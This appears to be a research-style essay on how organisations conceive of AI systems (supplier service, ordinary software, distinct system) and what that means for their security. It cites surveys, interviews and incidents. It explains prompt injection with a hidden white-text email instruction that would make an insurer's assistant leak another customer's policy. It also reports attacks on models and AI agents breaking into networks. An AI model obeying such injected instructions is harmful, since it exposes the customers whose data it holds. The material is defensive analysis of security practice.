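# How organisations think about AI systems, and what that does to their security practice

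## What a mental model of AI is, and how organisations come to have AI systems

Organisations of every kind now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly through large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then produce new text. Few organisations built the AI they use. A supplier provides the model or a finished product, and the organisation that puts it to use, called the deployer, connects it to its own staff, customers and records. Someone then has to secure the system so that outsiders cannot read private records through it or steer what it writes. Who does that work, and whether anyone does it, may depend on what people in the organisation think an AI system is, which psychologists would call their mental model of it.

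### From a person's picture to an organisation's

The idea of a mental model goes back to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events and decide what to do. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts his example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of gears and shafts that forecasts the tides even though it looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. More than 25 years later, Philip Johnson-Laird and others developed a separate theory of how people understand language. In this theory, a listener builds a small model of the situation described, matching its structure as far as possible, and draws conclusions from the model. Someone who hears that the fork is left of the plate and the plate is left of the cup pictures the row and sees at once that the fork is left of the cup.

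Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, was more interested in how poor these pictures usually are. In his chapter of *Mental Models* (1983) he distinguished four things: the system itself, t; an accurate account of it, such as an engineer's, C(t); the picture in the user's head, M(t); and a researcher's account of that picture, C(M(t)), which is "a model of a model". He watched people do sums on pocket calculators. They pressed the clear key several times between problems, even on machines that needed no clearing. The rule was wrong for most of the calculators, but it took almost no effort and worked on all of them, and Norman thinks a mental model only has to work. An organisation that puts every purchase through the same security questionnaire is doing much the same, though a wrong rule there can do more harm than an extra keystroke.

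Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, compared how engineers and psychologists used the term "mental model". They defined it as what lets a person describe what a system is for, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They admitted that this makes the term nearly a synonym for knowledge. For security purposes, it is enough to define a mental model more narrowly as a simplified picture of how a system works, what can go wrong with it and who must act.

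Mental models belong to individuals, so the concept has to be extended before it can apply to a company. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993; published in a journal in 1994) does this with the idea of a technological frame, which is the set of assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to understand technology in organisations. Individuals hold frames, and a group shares one when its members' frames are similar at the core. Technologists, managers and users tend to have different frames because they have different jobs.

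Their case was a consulting firm with more than 10,000 employees that was installing Lotus Notes, then a new product for email and shared databases. Orlikowski followed one office for five months in 1991, and the study drew on more than ninety interviews. On security, the chief information officer said that "Notes does not raise any new issues," because the firm's existing norms on client confidentiality would extend to it. The consultants disagreed. Senior ones worried about who could open databases that held salaries and performance reviews, and about managers who might take client information to a competitor. One wondered whether a court could subpoena the databases. The study covers only early use and reports no breach, so it doesn't show whose view of the risk was more accurate. But only the technologists and the chairman, who approved the purchase, took part in the decision, and the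 firm installed Notes on the technologists' assumptions.

Orlikowski and Gash argue that frames settle into routines over time, and that the routines are harder to change than the opinions were. Purchasing is a clear example. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. These cities buy AI under the same rules as pencils and school buses, and some of the rules apply only above a certain price. Staff can therefore adopt a free or cheap AI tool without the usual review, and without anyone having to decide that it is safe. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts and the sample leans towards large cities, so the study is better evidence of how this happens than of how common it is.

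Job descriptions, budgets and written policies work in a similar way, often through what they leave out. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a synthesis of earlier reviews, lists as open questions who is liable when a document written by AI and reviewed by a person turns out to be wrong, and how job descriptions should change to put checking first. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, and longer conversations with 100 of them. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that, in a small sample of 104 firms planning to adopt AI within a year, 47% had set no specific budget for it and another 25% did not know the figure. A firm with no budget for an AI tool is unlikely to have one for testing it. Very few of the 100 businesses had any internal policy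 on responsible use, and most had no plans to write one.

Staff can also influence an organisation's formal rules. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (Übellacker, 2025) describes how employees learn from using AI what it gets wrong and tell their colleagues, and how in some organisations this knowledge ends up in official governance. This is plausible, but the evidence is seven interviews for a master's thesis.

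### How researchers observe mental models, and where each method fails

Researchers cannot observe mental models directly, so they ask people about them, have people draw them, use surveys, or infer them from what an organisation spends.

Interviews give the most detail but depend most on the speaker. Rouse and Morris cite a study of process control operators whose actions did not match what they had said they would do. People may also tell an interviewer what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and knowledge held as an image can lose a lot when put into words. Drawings help with this loss. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) combined them with interviews, though two multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments. Refusals like these skew a sample, since the companies most careful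 about security may be the ones that refuse. Researchers can also introduce bias, as an engineer who studies operators is apt to assume that they think like engineers.

Surveys reach thousands of firms, but one person answers for each, and the result depends heavily on whom the surveyor asks and how. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees reported using AI in June 2026, while a survey of senior executives, which counted any use anywhere in the firm, found 71%. DSIT asked for the person in charge of technology and acknowledges that this cannot reveal shadow AI, the tools that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Only 9% of the businesses it called completed an interview.

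Spending is ambiguous evidence of how a firm thinks about AI, even though it is a fact rather than an opinion. Of the firms in DSIT's survey that were using AI, 27% said they had spent nothing on it in 2024. DSIT attributes this to free tools and to AI included in software that firms already pay for. A firm that spends nothing on AI security might think the supplier handles it, think its general security programme covers it, or have no money.

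The most serious difficulty is that what people say their organisation does can differ from what it actually does, without anyone lying. In DSIT's survey, 67% of AI-using firms reported significant human checking of AI output. In the longer interviews, most firms again said that somebody always reviews the output, but the reviewer was usually whoever had used the tool, and only a few firms had a procedure for it. A firm that reports significant checking may therefore be relying on one conscientious employee. The same caution applies to any survey in which firms report that they monitor or test their AI.

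### The parts of an AI deployment

An insurer with 400 staff might have an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their policies and drafts replies, which an employee checks and sends. The model, the trained program that turns text into other text, is only one part of this system. The application, which is fairly ordinary software, collects the email, adds the insurer's standing instructions, passes everything to the model and displays the draft. The system also includes data (the emails and policy records), a tool (the policy lookup) and permissions (whatever the account used for the lookup is allowed to open). The users are the insurer's employees, but customers matter nearly as much because they write much of what the model reads.

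Suppose a customer's email includes a line in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to look up somebody else's policy and put the details in its reply. The model receives the insurer's instructions and the email together as text, and it may treat the hidden line as one more instruction. An attack like this, in which an AI system follows instructions contained in text it reads, is called prompt injection. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) likens it to older injection attacks on software, in which a program treats what a visitor typed as a command. Prompt injection is much harder to filter out because the command is in everyday language. One kind of filter compares incoming text with known attacks, and another uses a second model trained to recognise them. Practitioners combine several such methods to get adequate protection.

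Prompt injection can be direct, when the user tries to override the developer's instructions, or indirect, when the instructions arrive inside a document or message, as in the insurer's case. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, an instruction to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate is an attack if an ordinary evaluator gives it and a legitimate exception if an authenticated administrator does. Because both use the same wording, a filter that checks only the words will get one of the two cases wrong. To do better, it would need information about who in the organisation may order what.

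The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the system can do. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text. The insurer's assistant is already a limited agent because it queries a database. If the insurer also let it send its own replies, change a customer's bank details or approve a claim, the hidden line in the email could make it do all of those things with no employee involved. Agents were rare among UK firms in early 2025, when 7% of the AI users in DSIT's survey had one. Very few of the people DSIT interviewed at length could say what the term "agent" meant.

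### Three ways of acquiring AI

The insurer could subscribe to a finished assistant from a software company, which runs both the model and the application. The insurer switches the assistant on, connects it to the mailbox and the policy database, and decides which employees may use it.

The insurer could instead have its own developers, or a contractor's, write an application that uses a supplier's model through an interface, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The application sends each email to the supplier's computers and receives a draft back. The insurer is then responsible for the standing instructions, the lookup and any bugs in either.

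The remaining route is to host a downloadable model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable computers can run them. The insurer can then keep the emails on machines it controls, but it has to look after the model as well as everything around it. Whichever route it takes, the insurer provides the customer data, sets the permissions and employs the users. Shared responsibility models, tables that assign each security task to the supplier, the deployer or both, are based on the differences between these routes.

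Organisations most often get AI as a finished product. Among the 598 firms in DSIT's survey that used AI for text, 71% had bought external or ready-to-use software, 14% had developed something in-house and 9% had paid an outside firm to develop it. Interviewees mostly put this down to a lack of expertise, and some to cost. "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own," said one interviewee in retail or distribution. In-house development was more common for machine learning in the broader sense, at 24%. Among larger firms, 46% planned to build their own applications or models with off-the-shelf tools in the following year, compared with 26% of all firms that used AI or planned to use it.

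These figures are from spring 2025, and adoption has grown since. The ONS's June 2026 results confirm the general pattern. They also show that free software was the most common way to adopt AI in manufacturing, in wholesale and retail, and in hotels and restaurants, a detail that DSIT's categories don't capture. Neither survey separates firms that build on a supplier's model from firms that host their own. DSIT's 14% can include both, along with firms that only adapted existing software, so the share that hosts a model is probably small, but neither survey measures it.

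### Three views, and the absence of one

The insurer's managers could see the same assistant in different ways. On the service view, it is a purchased service, and its security is mainly the supplier's job. On the software view, it is ordinary software, and the insurer's existing security programme will cover it. On the system view, it is a distinct kind of system with its own weaknesses, such as prompt injection, and the insurer must secure it.

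Nobody at the insurer may have considered the question, either. An employee pastes a customer's email into a free chatbot, likes the answer and does it again the next day, and the firm has an AI deployment with no contract, budget or owner. This kind of use may be common. In the ONS figures for mid-2026, 55% of employed people said they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported any use. The gap is only weak evidence, because the two surveys cover slightly different populations and the 55% includes people who use AI to study, which is not shadow AI. Even a boss who knows about the tool may have no particular view of it. An interviewee at one very small firm told DSIT that its deployment of AI was "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary", and gave the firm's size as the reason.

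## The view that the supplier secures the AI service

On the service view, an organisation that subscribes to an AI assistant buys the security along with it. The insurer with 400 staff already handles payroll this way. It chose a reputable payroll company, signed a contract and expects the company to keep intruders away from staff salary details, though it has never read the company's code. Many firms that used to run their own email servers now use a supplier, and few security professionals would call them careless.

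AI strengthens the argument, because the supplier keeps the weights and a customer can do even less about a rented model than about an email server. If the insurer found a phrase that made the assistant ignore its instructions, it could report the problem and wait, or stop using the product. The supplier also employs specialists the insurer could not attract, and it sees attacks on all its customers. If somebody tries a hidden instruction on a hotel chain, the supplier may add it to its filter before anybody tries it on the insurer. One fix reaches every customer, including those who never heard of the problem.

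There is little evidence that suppliers have these advantages with AI, and the nearest support comes from ordinary software. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opinions of ten software security practitioners from eight companies, who met in September 2025. Some thought build machines, the computers that assemble and test software, were safer when a cloud company ran them, because the company isolates them better and maintains them consistently. Others preferred to run their own, for the visibility and control. The group also wanted large platforms such as Google or GitHub to publish vetted collections of open-source code, so that smaller teams would have less to check themselves.

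### Who relies on the supplier

The plainest statement of the service view comes from a similar meeting six months earlier, in March 2025. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) describes the one-day meeting, which a US research centre on software supply chains held with 18 practitioners from 17 companies. Participants mentioned paying for the more popular models and leaving the companies behind them to deal with vulnerabilities and licences. Some could use only models that their organisation had approved. There was also a belief among participants that popular models were less vulnerable than newer ones from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, though the report mentions no test of this.

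Not everyone there agreed. Some worried that a supplier would train on their data and leak it, and some organisations had their own model for that reason. One participant said that nobody gets into the building without a badge "but the LLM gets access to everything", and told the others that "prompt injection is *your* problem." The meeting's rules forbid revealing who said what, and the report doesn't include how many people held each opinion. It does show that some security professionals hold the service view, as do buyers who know little about security.

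Interviews at other kinds of organisation have found the same trust, usually among a minority. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 people at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, held between December 2025 and April 2026. One interviewee called the large AI companies "big trusted vendors". Another called them "international juggernauts whose reputation would be critical", and so thought them unlikely to mishandle data. Those who trusted the suppliers believed that their organisation's normal purchasing checks could deal with the risk. Others were uneasy, and one wanted to know what internal controls the suppliers had. Most interviewees were senior managers, and only one had a job in security and risk.

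In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, recruited through the researchers' own contacts. Only three saw the AI provider as accountable for the system, while ten spoke of "having to have blind faith in third-party compliance", which the researchers list among participants' complaints. So an organisation can rely on its supplier, as the service view recommends, because staff see no alternative, even though they dislike the arrangement. McCormack and colleagues also write that non-technical staff placed responsibility with outside providers or compliance departments. Yet two of the three participants listed as holding the provider accountable work in IT infrastructure or cyber security. The sample is too small to show how job role affects these views, but job title alone doesn't seem to determine them.

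Microsoft is unusual because it is both employer and supplier. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, surveyed 885 of its product managers, 17% of those they emailed, and interviewed 15. A few expressed trust in the company's safeguards. One wrote that they were not very worried about privacy risks because Microsoft had solid controls around its AI tools. These employees have better grounds for their trust than the insurer would, since their colleagues run the controls.

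### Choosing well in place of checking

If the supplier does the security work, the customer's job is to choose the right supplier, and the customer's procurement and legal departments do most of the choosing before the purchase. The insurer would send the supplier a questionnaire, ask for its security certificates, negotiate contract terms about data and put the product on a list of tools that staff may use. It would not log what the assistant reads and does, or test the assistant by attacking it.

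The practitioners Rahman and colleagues met chose their models in much this way, based on company agreements, internal checks, where the data would be stored and whether the lawyers approved. To protect the data they sent to a model, they relied mostly on zero-retention terms (the supplier's promise not to keep the data), isolated environments and continuing legal review.

Official guidance on supplier reviews also relies on documents. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reproduces a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under which an organisation, or an independent third party, periodically reviews its suppliers. Reviewers consider intelligence reports, public information, the supplier's documented processes and controls, and its ability to assess its own suppliers. They could do all of this without examining the product. The standard is more demanding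 for the specialised chips that run AI. Organisations test a sample before accepting delivery, for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned code.

Approved lists are popular partly because they are easy to enforce. All 27 Australian organisations blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, after government advice, and many gave their staff Microsoft Copilot as the approved alternative to public chatbots. Several organisations monitored AI use with software that detects staff sending documents to outside services, and one recorded more than 1,300 alerts in a month. But this monitoring mainly covered unapproved tools.

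The approved products caused a different problem, because they changed after approval. Participants told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that suppliers switched on AI features in products the organisation already had, sometimes with the mention of AI "embedded in small text". One complained that suppliers "change the model whenever they want" and that customers cannot tell which model is running. The central control that lets a supplier patch every customer's product overnight also lets it change the product overnight. An insurer that approved an assistant in January may be running a rather different one in June. The questionnaire in its files would still describe January's product, though the insurer might notice the change if it kept logs or repeated a set of tests each month.

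### What suppliers tell buyers

A questionnaire is only as useful as its answers. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined the AI FactSheet in *Disclosure or Marketing?*. The FactSheet is a form of 23 open questions for suppliers that want to sell AI to US state and local governments, designed by the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations. The researchers scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine on the supplier side and ten in public bodies.

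Suppliers explained well enough what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top mark for this, but 22 earned the lowest mark for training data. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. The researchers also found empty boxes and broken links.

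The interviews help explain this. The coalition keeps a public, searchable register of completed forms, so suppliers treated the form as an advertisement, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. They also expected competitors to read it, which gave them a reason to leave things out. Many left things out simply because they didn't know them, having built their product on another company's model without being able to see its training data. The coalition mostly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each public body to judge the quality of the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works as the start of a conversation with a supplier, and that buyers should add independent audits, pilots or tests of their own.

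The FactSheet covers performance, data and governance far more than security, so a supplier with a poor form could still have excellent security. The insurer might also get fuller answers under a confidentiality agreement, since suppliers withheld answers partly for fear of publication. Even so, a buyer who cannot get an accuracy figure from a supplier is unlikely to get a frank list of the product's weaknesses by asking in the same way.

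Formal declarations have similar problems. The chief executive of any company that sells software to the US federal government must attest that the company develops it securely. At the March 2025 meeting that Lin and colleagues describe, some participants valued this requirement because it brought security to the attention of top management. Others pointed out that chief executives attest only to the best of their knowledge. They also said that many companies did just enough to comply. One participant explained that a company can avoid attesting to a product by not giving it a new version number, because products released before a certain date are exempt.

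### What a certificate examines

When the answers lack detail, public bodies turn to outside certifications. Kuehnert and colleagues found that they often use these, such as SOC 2 or ISO standards, as a rough guide to whether a supplier's basic practices are sound. For SOC 2, an accounting firm reviews a company's security practices and controls and issues a report that can decide whether the company wins a tender, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. ISO 27001 is the ISO standard for managing information security, and an outside auditor checks that a company meets it.

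For the supplier of the insurer's assistant, such a review would typically cover which staff can open customers' data, how the supplier removes the accounts of people who leave, and what it plans to do after a break-in. Certificates are more useful than security people sometimes assume, because the insurer could not check any of this itself and failures in these areas are a common way for a supplier to lose its customers' data.

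But neither certificate involves testing whether the assistant will follow an instruction hidden in white text in a customer's email. The auditor also does not look at the insurer's side of the arrangement, such as which policy records the insurer lets the assistant open. Kuehnert and colleagues note that there is no comparable certificate for how a model behaves. A newer standard, ISO 42001, extends the approach to managing AI, but McCormack and colleagues describe its guidance as high-level.

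Certificates also go out of date. *Fortress and Gatekeeper* (Chen and Anwar, 2026) argues that questionnaires, SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates each give evidence about a single moment, while a supplier's staff, habits and spending keep changing. This is slightly overstated for SOC 2 Type 2 reports, in which the auditor tests how controls worked over a period of months, but it holds for everything after that period ends.

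The company that wants the certificate pays the auditor, and McCormack and colleagues' interviewees had doubts about the result. Some described auditors who discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, and staff whose bonuses depended on passing. Two of the 15 spoke of financial pressure on auditors to sign off. Participants felt that even a site visit could not fully settle whether to trust another company's governance. These accounts come from people inside the process, and the researchers did not examine any audits.

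In March 2026 malware hit LiteLLM, a program that developers use to connect their applications to AI models. TechInformed, a technology news site, noted that the company was advertising SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. LiteLLM's compliance firm, Delve, was then in a public dispute about its practices. Delve denied issuing "fake" SOC 2 reports and said that independent licensed auditors issue the reports. Whoever is right about Delve, an honest SOC 2 report would not have guaranteed that LiteLLM's software was free of malware, because such reports cover a company's procedures.

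### The supplier's suppliers

The insurer's supplier has suppliers too. It may rent its computers from one company, its model from a second and its usage statistics from a third. Chen and Anwar call this transitive trust. Customers trust the supplier they can see, and that trust extends to companies the supplier chose, which the customers never see or approve.

Agency theory, an economic account of what happens when one party hands work to another whose conduct it cannot fully observe, helps explain why relying on a supplier for security is difficult. For example, a company may not know before signing a contract how well the supplier's staff resist fraudsters, or after signing whether the supplier is still spending money on security. Each extra supplier in the chain adds more that the company cannot see, both before and after the contract, and the company still has to answer to its own customers.

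One example is OpenAI, which used an analytics company called Mixpanel. In November 2025 attackers targeted Mixpanel's employees with fraudulent text messages and exported data about OpenAI's users. Mixpanel detected the messages on 8 November and knew of the export on 9 November, but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI notified users within 48 hours, and on 19 December it corrected its notice to include some ChatGPT users. A business that bought its AI from OpenAI would have waited more than two weeks to hear of an intrusion at a company it had never dealt with.

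The attackers may have got names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but they did not get conversations, passwords or payment details. Contracts tend to class the first group as less sensitive, but Chen and Anwar propose judging a leak by what an attacker could do with it. Someone who knows a person's name, employer and account identifier can write a convincing email about the breach itself and ask the person to replace their keys.

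The theory is based on one incident and on public documents, mostly the two companies' own statements. Chen and Anwar present it as a way of refining ideas that others still have to test. The incident also gives some support to the service view. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, reviewed the security of its other suppliers and raised its requirements for them, and a single small customer could hardly have made OpenAI do this.

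Deep supply chains are a particular problem in AI. NIST's guidance has reviewers ask whether a supplier can assess its own suppliers. The FactSheets suggest that many sellers of AI products cannot, at least for the underlying model.

### AI that comes with another licence

Organisations can acquire AI without deciding to buy it. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) found that in banks it often arrived as part of something else. The study drew on interviews with four people at banks and two consultants, and on 14 survey responses. It covered AI that helps security teams gather information about attackers, but the purchasing habits it describes could apply to any office software.

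One consultant said that clients often adopt AI features because they come with products the clients already have, without a clear strategy for using them. Institutions paid for AI modules inside larger security-monitoring packages, then left many of them switched off or confined to a test environment. One interviewee said, roughly, that if the supplier says the product has AI, the AI is there, but that doesn't mean anyone will use it. The researchers call this a "license-first trap". A bank in this position may never have assessed the AI as AI, and it may be unclear who at the bank is responsible for it.

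Karaosman and colleagues also found little monitoring of the models and little adversarial testing. One participant said that nobody tells them when a tool was last retrained or how anyone measures its performance. The banks did not simply trust their suppliers, though. Some declined to connect AI services to their work because they did not want to base decisions on models they didn't understand, and one security officer said that auditors would reject a conclusion nobody could explain. But the banks had not decided what to do with the AI features they left unused. The researchers recommend switching off by default any AI module that the organisation has not integrated, because attackers can still target an unused feature. This is sensible advice, and a buyer can follow it without knowing how models work.

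### When the alternative is nothing

Defenders of the service view have a good reply to most of these criticisms. They can say that a small organisation is better off with an imperfectly certified supplier than without one. Testing and monitoring take people who understand both security and machine learning, and the banks in Karaosman and colleagues' study said such people were nearly impossible to hire. A lettings agency with 12 staff has no chance of hiring them, so it won't build a testing programme if it stops relying on its supplier. It will probably have no security at all, or its staff will go back to free chatbots with no contract behind them.

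*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) supports the premise of this reply. According to the paper, the ways to attack AI agents have outgrown the expertise of typical developers and users. It recommends ready-made protection that developers could add without being experts in prompt injection, such as prebuilt sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach).

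The same recommendation also weakens the reply, since there would be no need to call for ready-made protection if suppliers already provided it everywhere. According to the paper, developers often leave security to vague instructions in the model's prompt, or to end users who cannot judge the risks. The lettings agency may believe that its supplier is handling security while the supplier's developers are counting on the agency to do it. Deciding what the assistant may open is also the agency's job, and it takes little expertise. If the agency connects the assistant to a shared drive that holds every tenant's bank details, the supplier cannot know that this was a mistake.

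## The view that AI is ordinary software

The insurer's head of IT was already deciding which drives and databases each program could open long before the firm bought an assistant. On the software view, the assistant is one more program. It logs in with an account, holds keys to other services, depends on third-party packages and sends data over a network. The insurer's security programme already has rules for each of these, so she should add the assistant to it and apply the rules properly, which many firms don't manage even for email.

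### How attackers usually get in

The main argument for this view is that attackers rarely need clever techniques. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the year to August 2026 and found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting an internet-facing application, sending phishing messages, misusing a valid account or coming in through remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. In Verizon's annual study of breaches, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports it, exploiting software flaws was the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier and ahead of stolen passwords. Someone who can read the insurer's policy records through an unpatched web server has no reason to hide instructions in an email.

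On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents to probe networks. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agents looked for default or leaked passwords, weak interfaces and misconfigured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The attacks did not target AI systems, and the victims need not have used any.

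The NCSC's judgement therefore supports the software view only indirectly. It applies to much of any AI deployment. The insurer's application, for example, holds a key to the supplier's model and a password for the policy database, and the agency warned that attackers' tools can now find a forgotten key in minutes. But the agency was not describing hidden instructions in a customer's email, and quoting it as if it were would be misleading.

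The judgement also covers only what attackers were using that autumn, often cheap open models. A week later the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In every completed run, they broke into a simulated company network that had strong controls and no planted way in. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he admitted that none of his advice was new, but he wanted organisations to act faster and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

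### What developers drew

People who build AI systems have often thought about security in much the same way. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 of them at European firms with fewer than 200 staff for a study that appeared at a security conference in August 2022. The paper dates the interviews to April to July 2019 but gives the COVID-19 pandemic as the reason for holding them online, so the year is presumably a misprint. Twelve of the 14 who filled in a background questionnaire had studied machine learning in lectures or seminars, and six had studied security.

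Each interview lasted about 40 minutes. The participant described one project, sketched it on a shared digital whiteboard from the incoming data to the finished product, and talked about where somebody might attack it. The researchers then described attacks from the academic literature and asked how each would work in that project. In poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that a model learns from. In evasion, the attacker alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In membership inference, the attacker uses the model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. One participant marked some threats in red before hearing about these attacks and added more in blue afterwards, while another drew no threats.

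When discussing attacks on the model, participants repeatedly described ordinary break-ins instead. One said that an attacker attempting evasion would have to know "which keys we use". Another thought that membership inference would require someone to log in to the company's computers. A third associated "backdoor", which in this field means a hidden trigger trained into a model, with malicious Python packages. A fourth said that to poison the model "you would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure", although an attacker could upload bad data as a user.

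Thirteen of the 15 mentioned a conventional defence such as encryption or passwords, and the other two mentioned no defence. Eight also mentioned something that would make an attack on the model harder, but they had often adopted it for other reasons. Five had people checking the system's work, but only two of them recognised this as protection.

The developers also took conventional threats more seriously than attacks on models. They all accepted that intruders steal passwords, but seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to attack a model, and four thought such attacks were someone else's responsibility, such as the client's or another team's. Six felt unsure of themselves when the subject came up. The software view is weaker in practice than in principle, because it should bring AI under the existing security programme, but these developers had left out the unfamiliar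 threats.

The drawings give more support to the software view. Academic research at the time mostly tested one model on its own, while the participants described whole workflows. Eleven presented their project as a sequence of steps, six mentioned several models or several pipelines, and five drew the model inside a larger system. Attackers also deal with that larger system. A participant who worked in cybersecurity had seen plenty of criminals commit semi-automated fraud "using gaps in the AI or the processes", though they had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, the academic name for attacks on models. The participants' broad view could also be vague. One answered "It's like everywhere" when asked to specify a threat.

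These findings are dated. The study came out three months before ChatGPT, and its participants built their own models. Its sample of 15 people at small firms also can't represent an industry. Bieringer and colleagues expected their findings to become outdated as awareness grew.

### What larger surveys added

Two of the same researchers led a larger survey, of 139 practitioners, so it is not an independent check. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked participants about the most pressing security problems before naming any attack. Conventional security came up 35 times and attacks specific to machine learning 21 times. The largest group of answers, 52, concerned data, and many were too vague to classify (such as "data leak"). One participant wrote that traditional attacks "are generally applicable in AI and those still seem to be most prevalent".

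Twenty-four participants, or 17.3%, had seen somebody get round an AI system at work. Only five of their accounts clearly involved an attack on the model. Two of those concerned image recognition in self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that the attacks were deliberate. In another, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Disgruntled insiders are a much older problem for security departments than AI. Four accounts were plainly conventional, including one of criminals using the firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and six were data breaches. The other nine gave too little detail to tell.

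These numbers fit the software view, though firms that don't look for attacks on their models will find few. Participants who had seen or expected an attack reported more protective measures, as did those whose organisations had used AI in production for longer. Company size made no significant difference. Participants were surveyed only once, so the results can't establish whether the attacks, expectations or production use came before the measures. The measures listed, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, would be familiar to any security team.

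In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, recruited partly at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, and 15 students. Two of the professionals took the software view outright, saying that companies could avoid attacks if they "followed basic security hygiene practices". Five had encountered a security vulnerability in a machine-learning project.

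The paper's main statistical result is that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning was not. If true, this would support the software view, which puts security staff in charge. But in the questionnaire printed with the paper, the question whose number matches the measure of concern asks whether machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem. Either the numbering is wrong or the test measured something else, and 12 people are too few to settle the matter.

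The students, at Carnegie Mellon University, tried two hacking puzzles built around machine learning. Twelve of the 15 solved the easier one, but none solved the harder one, in which they had to corrupt a bakery chatbot by feeding it misleading messages until it misclassified a cookie. Ten specialised in information security. Nine had learned about attacking websites from such puzzles, and only one had learned about attacking machine learning. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle, which many found too short for the second, so the result is better evidence of what security training usually includes than of what security students could learn. It agrees with a 2023 study by Mink and others, cited by Kakkad and colleagues, which interviewed 21 people and found that a lack of exposure to attacks on machine learning, and to the tools for dealing with them, was a key obstacle to awareness.

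### Who can reach the model

Another argument for the software view concerns access. Many academic attacks assume an attacker who can alter the training data, inspect the model or send it thousands of test inputs. If outsiders cannot do these things, then a conventional security programme that keeps outsiders out also deals with most attacks on AI.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) checked that assumption in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* with 271 people who worked directly with AI between April and July 2023. Of these, 71.6% gave third parties no access to their training data, and 75.5% gave them no access to their model. Only 4.1% gave third parties the model and the ability to send it inputs, both of which the best-informed evasion attacks require.

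Outsiders could query the model much more often, in 39.5% of cases. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let them send inputs and see the results but kept the training data and the model closed. Limits on the number of queries were usually either very tight or absent. Most published evasion attacks that work without seeing the model needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. Outsiders seldom have the access to a model's internals assumed in academic attacks, but all six attacks that the researchers examined were feasible against some participants' systems.

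Attackers could also get in indirectly. Almost half the participants adapted a third party's model, which an attacker could tamper with before it reached them. Some who kept their training data closed had drawn most of it from public sources, where anyone might have planted malicious data.

The survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it would have left out the insurer. Anyone who emails the insurer is sending input to its model, but if the researchers had asked the head of IT whether a third party could do this, she would probably have said no, since only employees can open the assistant. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists people who control a web page, PDF, email or support ticket that the system will later read as a separate type of attacker. They need no account on the insurer's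 systems and no access to the model's weights or training data.

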